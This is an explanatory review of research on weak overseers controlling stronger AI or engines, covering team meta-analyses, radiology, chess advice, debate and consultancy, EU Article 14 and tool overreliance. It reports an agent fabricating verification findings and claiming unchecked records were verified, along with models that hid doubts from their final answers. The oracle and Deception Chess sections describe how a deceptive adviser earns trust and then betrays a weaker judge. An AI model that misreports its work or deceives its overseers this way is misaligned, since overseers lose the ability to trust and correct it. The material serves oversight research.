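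| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better party, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. Creative tasks may be an exception, but only 34 results came from them, and their average gain could be due to chance.

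The last two rows matter most for a controller, because it directs something stronger than itself. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. That seems plausible, and it would mean that weaker controllers are also worse at judging when to overrule the optimizer.

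The comparison is slightly unfair to teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the team then has to beat that lucky score. But this bias can't explain the whole pattern, because it also applies to teams whose human was stronger, and those teams gained. A more serious limit is that in over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the experiments provide little evidence about other ways to divide the work.

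### Would practice help?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed the same 74 papers again and found that a typical experiment had one session, about 30 questions and no practice. Participants usually weren't told which answers were correct, and only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

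Teams with feedback did somewhat better than their stronger member (g = 0.12) and teams without it did somewhat worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. Those teams averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

The first of those two figures rests on only 24 results, with a range of −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments compared people who received feedback with otherwise identical people who did not. Still, the idea fits the theorem by Peng and his co-authors, in which a record of past outcomes is one of the few things that can make combining judgements safe. Berger and colleagues also found, in three experiments that had published every answer, that participants learned to follow the AI more when it was better than they were, provided they had useful information to learn from. Learning to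 defer would bring a weak controller's score closer to the AI's own, but could not raise it above that.

Newer AI systems have not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Teams of humans and AI again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35, with a range from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 results, because few measured the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents' errors probably remain. But they found much the same pattern in 2024, with almost entirely different papers.

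### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Most of these experiments used students or online workers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They compared the diagnoses with those of five experienced chest specialists, counting a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

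The AI saw only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took 4% longer. But clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

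Agarwal and his co-authors estimated how well a perfect combination of radiologist and AI could perform. Their score was the chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The AI alone scored 0.85 and the ideal combination 0.88, so even a radiologist who weighed everything perfectly would have added only a little to this AI.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's estimates improved diagnoses when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

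To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists changed their minds:

log-odds after advice = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds before advice).

For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what the reader didn't already know. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight (b was less than d) and treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

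Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray, decides it is harmless and puts the probability at 5%. The AI reports 50% because of the same shadow. If its estimate is based on nothing else, the right answer is still 5%. But a radiologist who treats the report as new evidence will multiply the odds by nine, because that is how far the AI's estimate is above the odds at the 10% base rate. This raises the radiologist's estimate from 5% to 32%. Giving the report half weight on the log-odds scale still raises it to 14%.

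A radiologist can therefore trust the AI too little on average and still follow it in the wrong cases. A general warning against over-trusting AI might make this worse, because the radiologist would also give less weight to the AI's useful evidence. The radiologist needs to know whether the AI's prediction reflects evidence they haven't already considered, and they can't tell that from the probability alone.

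### Advice during a chess game

Chess experiments show another drawback of advice, even when it is correct. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes full games played by about 300 people from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments, an AI tool either showed the player the best move, warned that the decision was important, or did nothing.

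Players who were shown the best move played better on that move, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Warnings helped less at first but led to stronger play on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help were better than none. Warnings gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, but helped weaker players less.

Poulidis and colleagues think the recommended moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. The resulting positions may also have contributed. Barthelemy's work on high-entropy lines suggests that an engine's best move can lead to a position that only an engine would play well. In either case, a controller who follows an optimizer for one step and then continues alone may lose some of that step's benefit.

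That experiment did not test whether players could reject bad advice. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides data from another experiment, in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles, choosing their own move before using the AI's help. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work by Chong's team as evidence that people's confidence in themselves may affect how much they rely on the AI more than their confidence in the AI does.

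Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament players to evaluate positions and let them revise their answers after seeing an adviser's. Weak players have the most to gain from advice, but good advice didn't narrow the gap between them and strong players, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation.

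### Judges who knew the model was usually right

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported an encouraging early test in which people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people without it or the chatbot alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those results in *Confirmation bias* and suspected a simpler explanation, that people may have succeeded by answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Deferring only when they don't know the answer works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

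The researchers then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, which few participants knew much about. They told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They guessed, questioned the model, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's original answer every time would have scored 75%.

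Participants got fewer questions right than they would have by accepting all of the model's original answers. Those answers were wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. The original answers were right on 576, and participants' overall score implies that they got about 473 of these right and lost about 103. Only about 41% of their departures from the model's answer were correct, and they needed more than 50% to improve on its score. In 20 of the 72 questions they gained, the model had itself switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so those gains owed little to participants' judgement.

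In the second study, 106 freelancers had far more time. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%. At $17.50 a question, the basic pay came to about $89,000, and the answers were no more accurate than if participants had accepted every one from the model, which would have cost nothing. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer, even if that part didn't determine whether the answer was right.

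Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer did harm, particularly as two others scored only 50% and 58%. But the AI's answer did not visibly help, although it was right three times in four.

The participants had some ability to spot errors, since in both studies they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But this ability didn't make up for the correct answers they rejected.

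### Do explanations help?

Explanations are the most popular way to help people decide when to reject an AI's advice, but on average they do little. In 2024, Vaccaro and her co-authors found that explanations had no significant effect on how human-AI teams performed compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans working alone, but that could be because people accepted more advice from a stronger AI.

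*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the two effects. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

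Some explanations make people better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show similar examples with explanations that highlight important features. Examples made people between 0.3% and 32.9% more likely to switch to correct advice. They also made people 1.0% to 24.6% less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong, compared with no explanation. This tradeoff can be worthwhile if the AI is much stronger than the person, but it makes the person less useful as a check.

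*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counter unjustified rejection without encouraging blind acceptance. This would need a reliable way to tell how much the user trusts the AI in each case.

### Arguments for both sides, and answering first

Half the participants in the first confirmation-bias study also read the model's arguments for *both* answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong. Overall, they were 73% accurate and the others 69%, but that difference could be chance, and neither group was more accurate than the model, at 75%.

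Arguments for both sides also made people's probability estimates less accurate. The Brier score (lower is better), which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. The arguments made people doubt the model more, which helped on the quarter of questions the model got wrong but hurt on the rest. They would probably be more useful where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

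Asking people to answer before they see the advice is meant to stop them from anchoring on it. Recchia and his co-authors had everyone do this in both studies, so it is not sufficient, but they had no comparison group to measure whether it helped. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists diagnosed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Agarwal and his co-authors found no sign that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. A reading took more than two and a half minutes on average, and reading each case twice can nearly double the work.

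Answering first may be more valuable for the record it leaves of who was right when the person and the AI disagreed.

### Sending only some cases to a person

Another remedy is to stop showing people advice that they can't use well. Agarwal and his co-authors calculated how best to assign each patient, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. Most patients were best left to the AI alone or a radiologist alone. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist with the AI would have been the best choice much more often.

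Other evidence supports this but is weaker. The 2024 meta-analysis had only four results, from three experiments, in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task. These averaged +0.22, with a range from −0.42 to 0.87. By 2026 the three researchers had enough results to find that teams that divided the work did statistically significantly better, relative to their stronger member, than other teams. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these teams may also differ in other ways.

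Routing can fail at the step that decides which cases a person sees. Using the AI's confidence to decide works only if the AI has low confidence when it is wrong, but KataGo usually stayed confident until it was too late to stop a ring attack.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

European law will require many AI systems to allow for human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

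- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but these requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and policing, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. Most systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

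A provider can supply a stop button, a way to reject the output, and documentation of known weaknesses, but there is much less evidence that people will use these at the right times. Knowing that a model makes mistakes seems to help little. Participants in the confirmation-bias studies knew that the model was sometimes wrong, and many were well paid to find its errors, but they did no better than if they had accepted all of its output.

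*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem will grow as systems improve, because people trust more accurate systems more and so are less likely to notice when they fail. The post goes too far in claiming that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems. Article 14 names automation bias, though it deals with it mainly by making overseers aware of it.

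These experiments only partly test the law, because they mostly count every error equally, whereas Article 14 aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the override rule, an overseer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having, but someone would have to show that overseers catch the harmful cases.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. Suppose each person rejects a wrong match 40% of the time, about the rate at which people overrode wrong advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. One reviewer would let through 60% of wrong matches, and two reviewers with independent errors would let through 36%. If the same resemblance fools both,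 the figure stays closer to 60%. Two reviewers will also reject more correct matches than one. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers reject wrong outputs or keep correct ones.

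## What if the advice may be deliberately misleading?

People miss many wrong outputs even when nobody is trying to fool them. An adviser who wants the controller to fail can also choose which mistakes to recommend. Suppose a chess player recognises 60% of an engine's bad moves. An adviser who knows which ones the player misses can recommend only those, so the player may catch almost none.

Advice may be deliberately misleading if somebody has trained the tool for a goal other than giving good advice, or if a general system presents the tool's results. For example, a language model that reports a chess engine's analysis could leave out the best move, and a player who relies on the summary can't catch this without reading the engine's output directly. A chess engine doesn't deliberately mislead by itself, because it only optimizes its score and its errors don't depend on who reads the output.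 Even a weakened Stockfish doesn't choose its worse moves by how convincing they look.

### Helpful and harmful oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by sending messages. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed building chess oracles as practice for dealing with powerful general ones. The player gets one oracle for the whole game. It is far stronger than the player, and its advice is aimed at making the player either win or lose. The player knows the odds of each aim but not which one the oracle has.

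At first, the player, the opponent and both kinds of oracle would be AI programs that learn by playing, as AlphaZero did. Human players could later replace the AI player. Before each move, the oracle sends one or more suggested moves, perhaps with reasons. The player and the opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that any advantage comes from the oracle. The player first chooses a move, then may keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, which shows whether the advice has any effect.

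The main thing to measure is how likely the oracle must be to be helpful before the player does better by listening to it. Suppose a player wins half the games when playing alone, all of them when obeying a helpful oracle, and none when obeying a harmful one. If the oracle has a 40% chance of being helpful, a player who always obeys wins 40% of the time, and one who never listens wins 50%. To win more than half the games, the player has to tell good advice from bad at least some of the time. Miller and colleagues would be more encouraged if players stopped listening only when the chance of a helpful oracle fell below 20% than if they stopped at 40%. They also suggest varying the skill gap and the length of the messages, and letting the player ask questions.

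Nearly lost positions would spoil the measurement, because a player with a 5% chance of winning improves its odds by blindly obeying the oracle as soon as the oracle is more than 5% likely to be helpful.

### When good advice proves nothing

A harmful oracle can say anything that a helpful one can. Very strong moves can also look strange, so honest advice may make the player suspicious. A helpful oracle might therefore learn to suggest only moves the player can understand. Miller and colleagues think that if the player turned out to do best by following only such moves, comprehensibility might be the key to handling more powerful oracles too.

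Good advice proves good intentions only if a harmful adviser would lose too much by giving it. The paper illustrates this with a game in which a player opens two doors in turn and gets advice from an oracle before each. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small one, and the rest hide nothing. Say the prizes are worth 10 and 2. A helpful oracle points to the great prize first. A harmful oracle won't copy this, because it would let the player win 10 just to keep them from winning 2. Once the player finds the great prize, they can safely follow the second piece of advice.

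Now suppose that one door also hides a trap that makes the player lose 100, but only if it is the second door opened. The harmful oracle gains by giving away 10 to cause a loss of 100, so it will also point to the great prize first, and the player can't tell from finding the prize whether the oracle is harmful.

Chess is closer to the version with the trap, since one blunder can lose a game after twenty good moves. An adviser can therefore build up a good record in order to exploit it later, which weakens one of the safeguards that Peng et al. identified, a record of each party's past predictions. A deceiver who helps too much does run a risk, because the player may reach a position that is easy to win without advice.

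Miller and colleagues built none of these oracles. They hoped to repeat the experiment in Go, other games and simulated engineering tasks. If the same way of handling advice worked in all of them, they would expect it to work with a powerful general oracle. If it worked only under some conditions, people could use such an oracle only under those conditions. Extending the results to a general oracle is the least certain step. They concede that the games would not prepare anyone for an oracle that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests, and they warn that developers who outwit a chess oracle might become overconfident.

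A crude harmful oracle would probably be easy to build today. Maia can predict which moves look natural to a player of a given strength, and Stockfish can find the ones that lose, but arguing for those moves would be harder.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In October 2023 Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed a version with human advisers, based on an idea from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faces a chess program and discusses each move with three stronger players, two of whom secretly want the weak player to lose. Zane organised two games:

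| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | About 800–900 (US rating) | New to chess |
| Advisers | About 1500–1600 (US rating) | About 1900 (Chess.com rating) |
| Honest advisers | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 (US rating) | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com but probably weaker |
| Time limit | 3 hours in total | 3 hours in total |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |

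*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The player, Alex, won, but finished 70% confident that the honest adviser was aphyer, one of the deceivers. Aphyer had planned to gain Alex's trust with good advice and betray him later, but Komodo played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal.

Aphyer also helped Alex by accident. On move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move that aphyer also thought was best. To put Alex off, aphyer made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something else. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Zane's move would have been a mistake.

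The other deceiver, Adam, gave himself away. He suggested a pawn move that turned out to be White's first big mistake, and Alex noted that he had recommended it. Adam also kept suggesting a king move that everyone else disliked. He felt he couldn't drop it, because an honest adviser wouldn't give up a good move just because two liars objected.

Suspicion also hurt the honest adviser. On move 30 Zane recommended a pawn advance that led to a winning endgame, but it looked like a sacrifice, so Alex chose another move. Zane later wondered whether it would have been better to withhold good moves that looked suspicious. Miller and colleagues foresaw this problem for a helpful oracle.

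Alex mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers. He avoided positions that looked risky and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He found it much easier to judge suggestions than to find good moves himself, but he doubted that this would work with a larger gap in skill.

The gap was larger in the second game. The player, Max, could follow lines only one or two moves deep, so the advisers argued from general principles, and the honest one found it hard to show why his suggestions were better. On move 22 a deceiver told Max to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but time was short, so Max played it at once and White took his queen.

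Max said afterwards that he was sure this adviser had been lying, though he may have concluded this because of the blunder. He had also misunderstood the rules and expected only one liar. He lost even though he had identified a liar, while Alex misjudged who was honest and still won, so a player needs to recognise bad moves as well as dishonest advisers.

Two games are far too few to show whether players can use such advice. On Zane's estimates, Alex was about 400 rating points weaker than Komodo and could expect to score 0.09 points per game without advice. If Max's chances were no better, there would be up to a 17% chance of at least one win between them even if the advice were useless. Zane ran only these two games, but has suggested automating the experiment by having language models play every role, with access to chess engines of different strengths. That could produce thousands of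 games, though it would no longer test people.

### One adviser or two opponents?

In a setup called consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and takes questions from a weaker judge. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers. Zhang and colleagues report that in experiments with both human and AI judges, consultancy produced less accurate verdicts than debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

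Julian Michael and colleagues ran one of these experiments with people in 2023. The judges answered questions about a story that only the advisers could read and quote from. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many of the errors in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

The advantage of debate depends on how often a single adviser would mislead. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the adviser's correct answers and rejects 58% of the wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, the judge scores 74%, as in the experiment. If only a tenth are wrong, the same judge scores about 87%, which is better than the 84% for debate, but a judge who accepted every answer would do better still, scoring 90%.

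The judges in Michael's experiment also lacked information that a quotation could supply, whereas a weak chess player sees the whole board but lacks the skill to evaluate it. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI judges and found that it clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On other tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Chess is like those other tasks, so the results with human judges probably overstate how much debate would help a weak player.

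*AI debate* (Willis, 2023) tried written chess debates on LessWrong readers. It presents two positions, each with an honest and a deceptive "AI", and Willis wrote all four parts. In the first position, three of the five readers who chose a side picked the deceiver's move, including the strongest player, rated 2100. However, both moves were good for Black, so this is little evidence of whether the deception worked.

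The second position was a better test, because the honest adviser's move left White two pawns ahead and the deceiver's left White two pawns behind. One reader, who estimated his strength at about 1450 on Chess.com, questioned both advisers at length and then chose the deceiver's move with 75% confidence.

The deceiver had claimed that White would win material if Black captured a certain pawn. That was true, but Black got the better position in return. The reader accepted the claim and asked about a different reply by Black. While answering another question, the honest adviser mentioned that the same series of captures slightly favoured Black after a different first move. The reader did not use this strong clue. He later said he would have needed to ask the honest adviser at least two more questions.

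Willis's rules made this harder, because the advisers answered the reader's questions but did not respond to each other, which was closer to two separate consultancies than to a debate. An opposing adviser allowed to respond could have attacked the false claim directly, though a reader of that playing strength might still not have known whom to believe.

Judges could also learn to withhold a verdict. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a human-judged experiment that aims for this. The debaters can offer evidence that the judge can check, such as code to run. A judge who thinks one debater argued much better should still put the odds at 50–50 unless the evidence fully settles the question. This should reduce confident errors like that of Willis's reader, but it only helps if the controller can wait, and a chess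 player has to move.

### Deceivers who were told to deceive

The deceivers in these experiments were all playing assigned roles. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that a model told to play a deceptive character may be following instructions in a fictional setting. If so, catching it is poor evidence that the same method could catch a model that deceives for its own reasons. This objection is most serious for methods that look for signs of deceptive intent, and less so for a judge who examines only the advice, because a losing move is equally bad whatever the adviser intended. But a volunteer who takes part for three hours is probably much less skilled at deceiving than a system trained on millions of games against the same kind of judge.

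The chess players also knew that somebody was lying to them. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbot advice on cybersecurity, participants did three tasks with a harmless chatbot and then two with one trained to give incorrect advice, and they learned of the switch only at the end. This is the strategy aphyer had planned. It is also more realistic, since users of a misleading tool would probably not be warned. But the harmful chatbot always came last, so tiredness or practice could also explain any change in behaviour.

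### When the judge can't play on

When two advisers disagree about a move, a chess player can test their advice by watching them play the position out against each other. Many real decisions don't allow this test, and Zane wanted to keep it out of the games because nobody can try out a dangerous plan in the real world just to see who was right. A commenter pointed out that playing a position out is hard to separate from arguing about it, since the advisers argue by naming a move, its refutation, and the answer to that. Over a whole game, the player also sees how earlier advice turned out, as Alex did with Adam's pawn move.

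A hospital can't go back and try a different treatment on the same case, and a company that builds one factory never sees how the alternative would have done. Chess experiments probably overstate how well judges would make such decisions.

Even in chess, the test helps only if the player has time to use it and can understand the result. Max could have looked one move ahead and refuted the advice to take the rook, but he was in a hurry. Willis's reader rechecked the position with an engine and still couldn't see why Black was winning six moves later.

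Many decisions can be partly tested. In one of the tasks that Miller and colleagues propose, the player designs a cheap bridge that must survive a physics simulation, and a harmful oracle suggests improvements that contain a hidden flaw. If the oracle knows which loads the simulation will apply, it can put the flaw where none of them will expose it. The player could make this harder by choosing the loads at random after the design is final. The protocol from Zhang and colleagues also relies on the adviser being unable to prepare for a check that nobody has chosen yet.

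## Does it work when the controller is another AI?

Language models now routinely direct narrow tools. They run code, search the web and pass problems to solvers for users.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a correspondence player with Black needs only a draw to win a tournament, and asks a language model with access to Stockfish for a move. The model has four things to do, and each can go wrong:

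| Step | What the model does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate | Writes the position in the engine's notation and sets the search | Puts a piece on the wrong square, or looks for the highest score when a safe draw would do |
| Read | Interprets the moves and scores that come back | Takes a score given from Black's side as if it were from White's |
| Decide | Accepts or overrides the recommendation | Accepts a bad move, or replaces a good one |
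| Report | Tells the player what to do and why | Leaves out a doubt, or makes up a reason |

Errors in the first step are especially hard to notice, because the engine then gives a good answer to the wrong question.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash misread a verification tool's result. The model was handling records that made no spatial sense and should have refused to report them as verified. It ran a tool that doesn't check for spatial errors, then concluded that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment". In another case, it skipped a verification tool that its instructions required and made up the findings.

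### How well do language models play chess?

Until recently, most language models could barely finish a game of chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested models against an opponent that moved at random, letting them view the board, list the legal moves and choose one. Models trained to reason before answering won 45% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for other models. The strongest model tested against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3 on a low setting, had an estimated rating of 758.

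The best models are now as strong as good club players. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996, Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 and o3 at 1334. Gemini's rating is based on only 13 games, so its 95% range is 2038 to 2449. The site gives each model the position and the moves so far, allows one retry after an illegal move, and anchors the scale with engines of known strength, including versions of Maia. The site's author expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

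The site converts Gemini's rating of 2243 to roughly 2130 on the international chess federation's scale. A player of that strength could expect to score about one point in 360 games against an engine rated 3155. The conversion is rough, but a language model directing a chess engine is clearly much weaker than the engine.

No controlled study seems to have compared a language model directing a chess engine with the same engine playing alone. Chess tests for language models usually withhold engines because they measure the model's own play. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites work in which adding search to a language model brought it to grandmaster level. This shows that search improves the model, much as copying an engine improves a club player, but not that a model can improve an engine. By the override rule, a model rated 2130 would almost certainly make the results worse if it replaced Stockfish's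 moves on its own judgement. It might still help by setting the right goal, as a person can, but only if the user has told it that goal.

### Accepting a wrong result

There is much better evidence on whether models notice that a tool is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools and secretly altered what the tools returned. In web searches, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. In summaries written by a second language model, they replaced a main claim with a false one. In arithmetic, they changed each number in the output of the model's code by between 1% and 100%, and reversed its sign half the time.

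| Tool | Correct without the tool | Accepted the wrong output | Accepted it on items the model could get right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the most worrying because it covers only items that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. Acceptance rates varied widely between models. With code, Muse Glimmer-30B accepted 4.9% of the wrong results and GPT-5.4 nano accepted 60.4%. Even when the researchers made the errors larger, multiplying or dividing the results by a factor of between 2 and 101, the models accepted 24.5% of the wrong results.

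Accepting a surprising result from a calculator is usually sensible, though. Suppose a model gets 85% of sums right and the code fails once in 10,000 runs. When the two disagree, the model is right in only about one case in 1,800. The experiment made the code wrong every time, which the models had no reason to expect. They also accepted the same wrong numbers much less often when the numbers came from the user or appeared as background text, so their acceptance apparently depended partly on the source.

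This defence is limited because a model that doubted the code could have asked it for 2 + 2, and the altered answer would have exposed the fault. The defence is also weaker for web searches, which return wrong information far more often than code gets a sum wrong. The researchers tested four stronger models only on searches: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models accepted about half of the wrong answers overall, and 33% to 40% on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Models released since then may do better.

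Some models' written reasoning included doubts about the tool's result, and sometimes even the correct value, but their final answers gave the wrong value without a warning. Telling the models to verify the tools' output made them accept wrong output less often for all three tools, and mostly preserved accuracy when the output was correct.

### Ignoring a right result

Models also reject correct output. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source models that solve maths problems by writing and running code. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached through its own reasoning.

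In 40% to 60% of the problems the models got wrong, the model's reasoning conflicted with the code's output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For every combination of four models and four sets of problems, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result from the code. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model is right to disagree with its code.

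Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how confident the model was while writing the code. They scored each program by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the model's most likely choice at each step, so that a few uncertain steps would pull the score down. If the score was above a threshold, they told the model to accept the result. Otherwise they told it to use the result to rethink its work. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models.

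The method applies to the step where a mistake is most likely. A computer will almost certainly run the code correctly, but the code may not express the problem. A controller that is unsure of its own formulation has good reason to doubt the answer, even if the optimizer is perfect.

The same threshold may not suit every tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence matches its results better with some types of tools than with others.

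### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

A controller can also shape an optimizer in advance, by supplying the answers it learns from. In 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model, researchers there tested what happens when those answers come from something weaker. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct answers, then used its answers, mistakes included, to train a larger one. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

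PGR = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught correctly − weak model).

Suppose the weak model solves 20% of chess puzzles, and the strong model solves 60% after learning from correct answers but only 30% after learning from the weak model. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/40, or 25%. A PGR of 0% means the strong model has only matched its teacher, and 100% means it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

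For the chess puzzles, the models had to give the first move of the solution. The PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, the PGR was lower for larger students.

Part of this fall comes from the formula. If a larger student than the one in the example still solves 30%, but could reach 80% if trained on correct answers, the PGR drops from 25% to 17% even though accuracy hasn't fallen. The results roughly followed this pattern. Larger students had more to gain from good teaching, but their accuracy levelled off when they learned from a weak teacher.

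On language tasks, by contrast, the PGR rose with the size of the student and was often above 50% for the largest. Changing the training to reward the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher, raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student. Burns and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher doesn't have to supply new skills if it can draw out abilities the student already has. Their models were trained on text written by people, so they probably already had much of the ability the language tasks required. Chess skill may have been harder to draw out, and superhuman skill might be harder still, since no human text demonstrates it.

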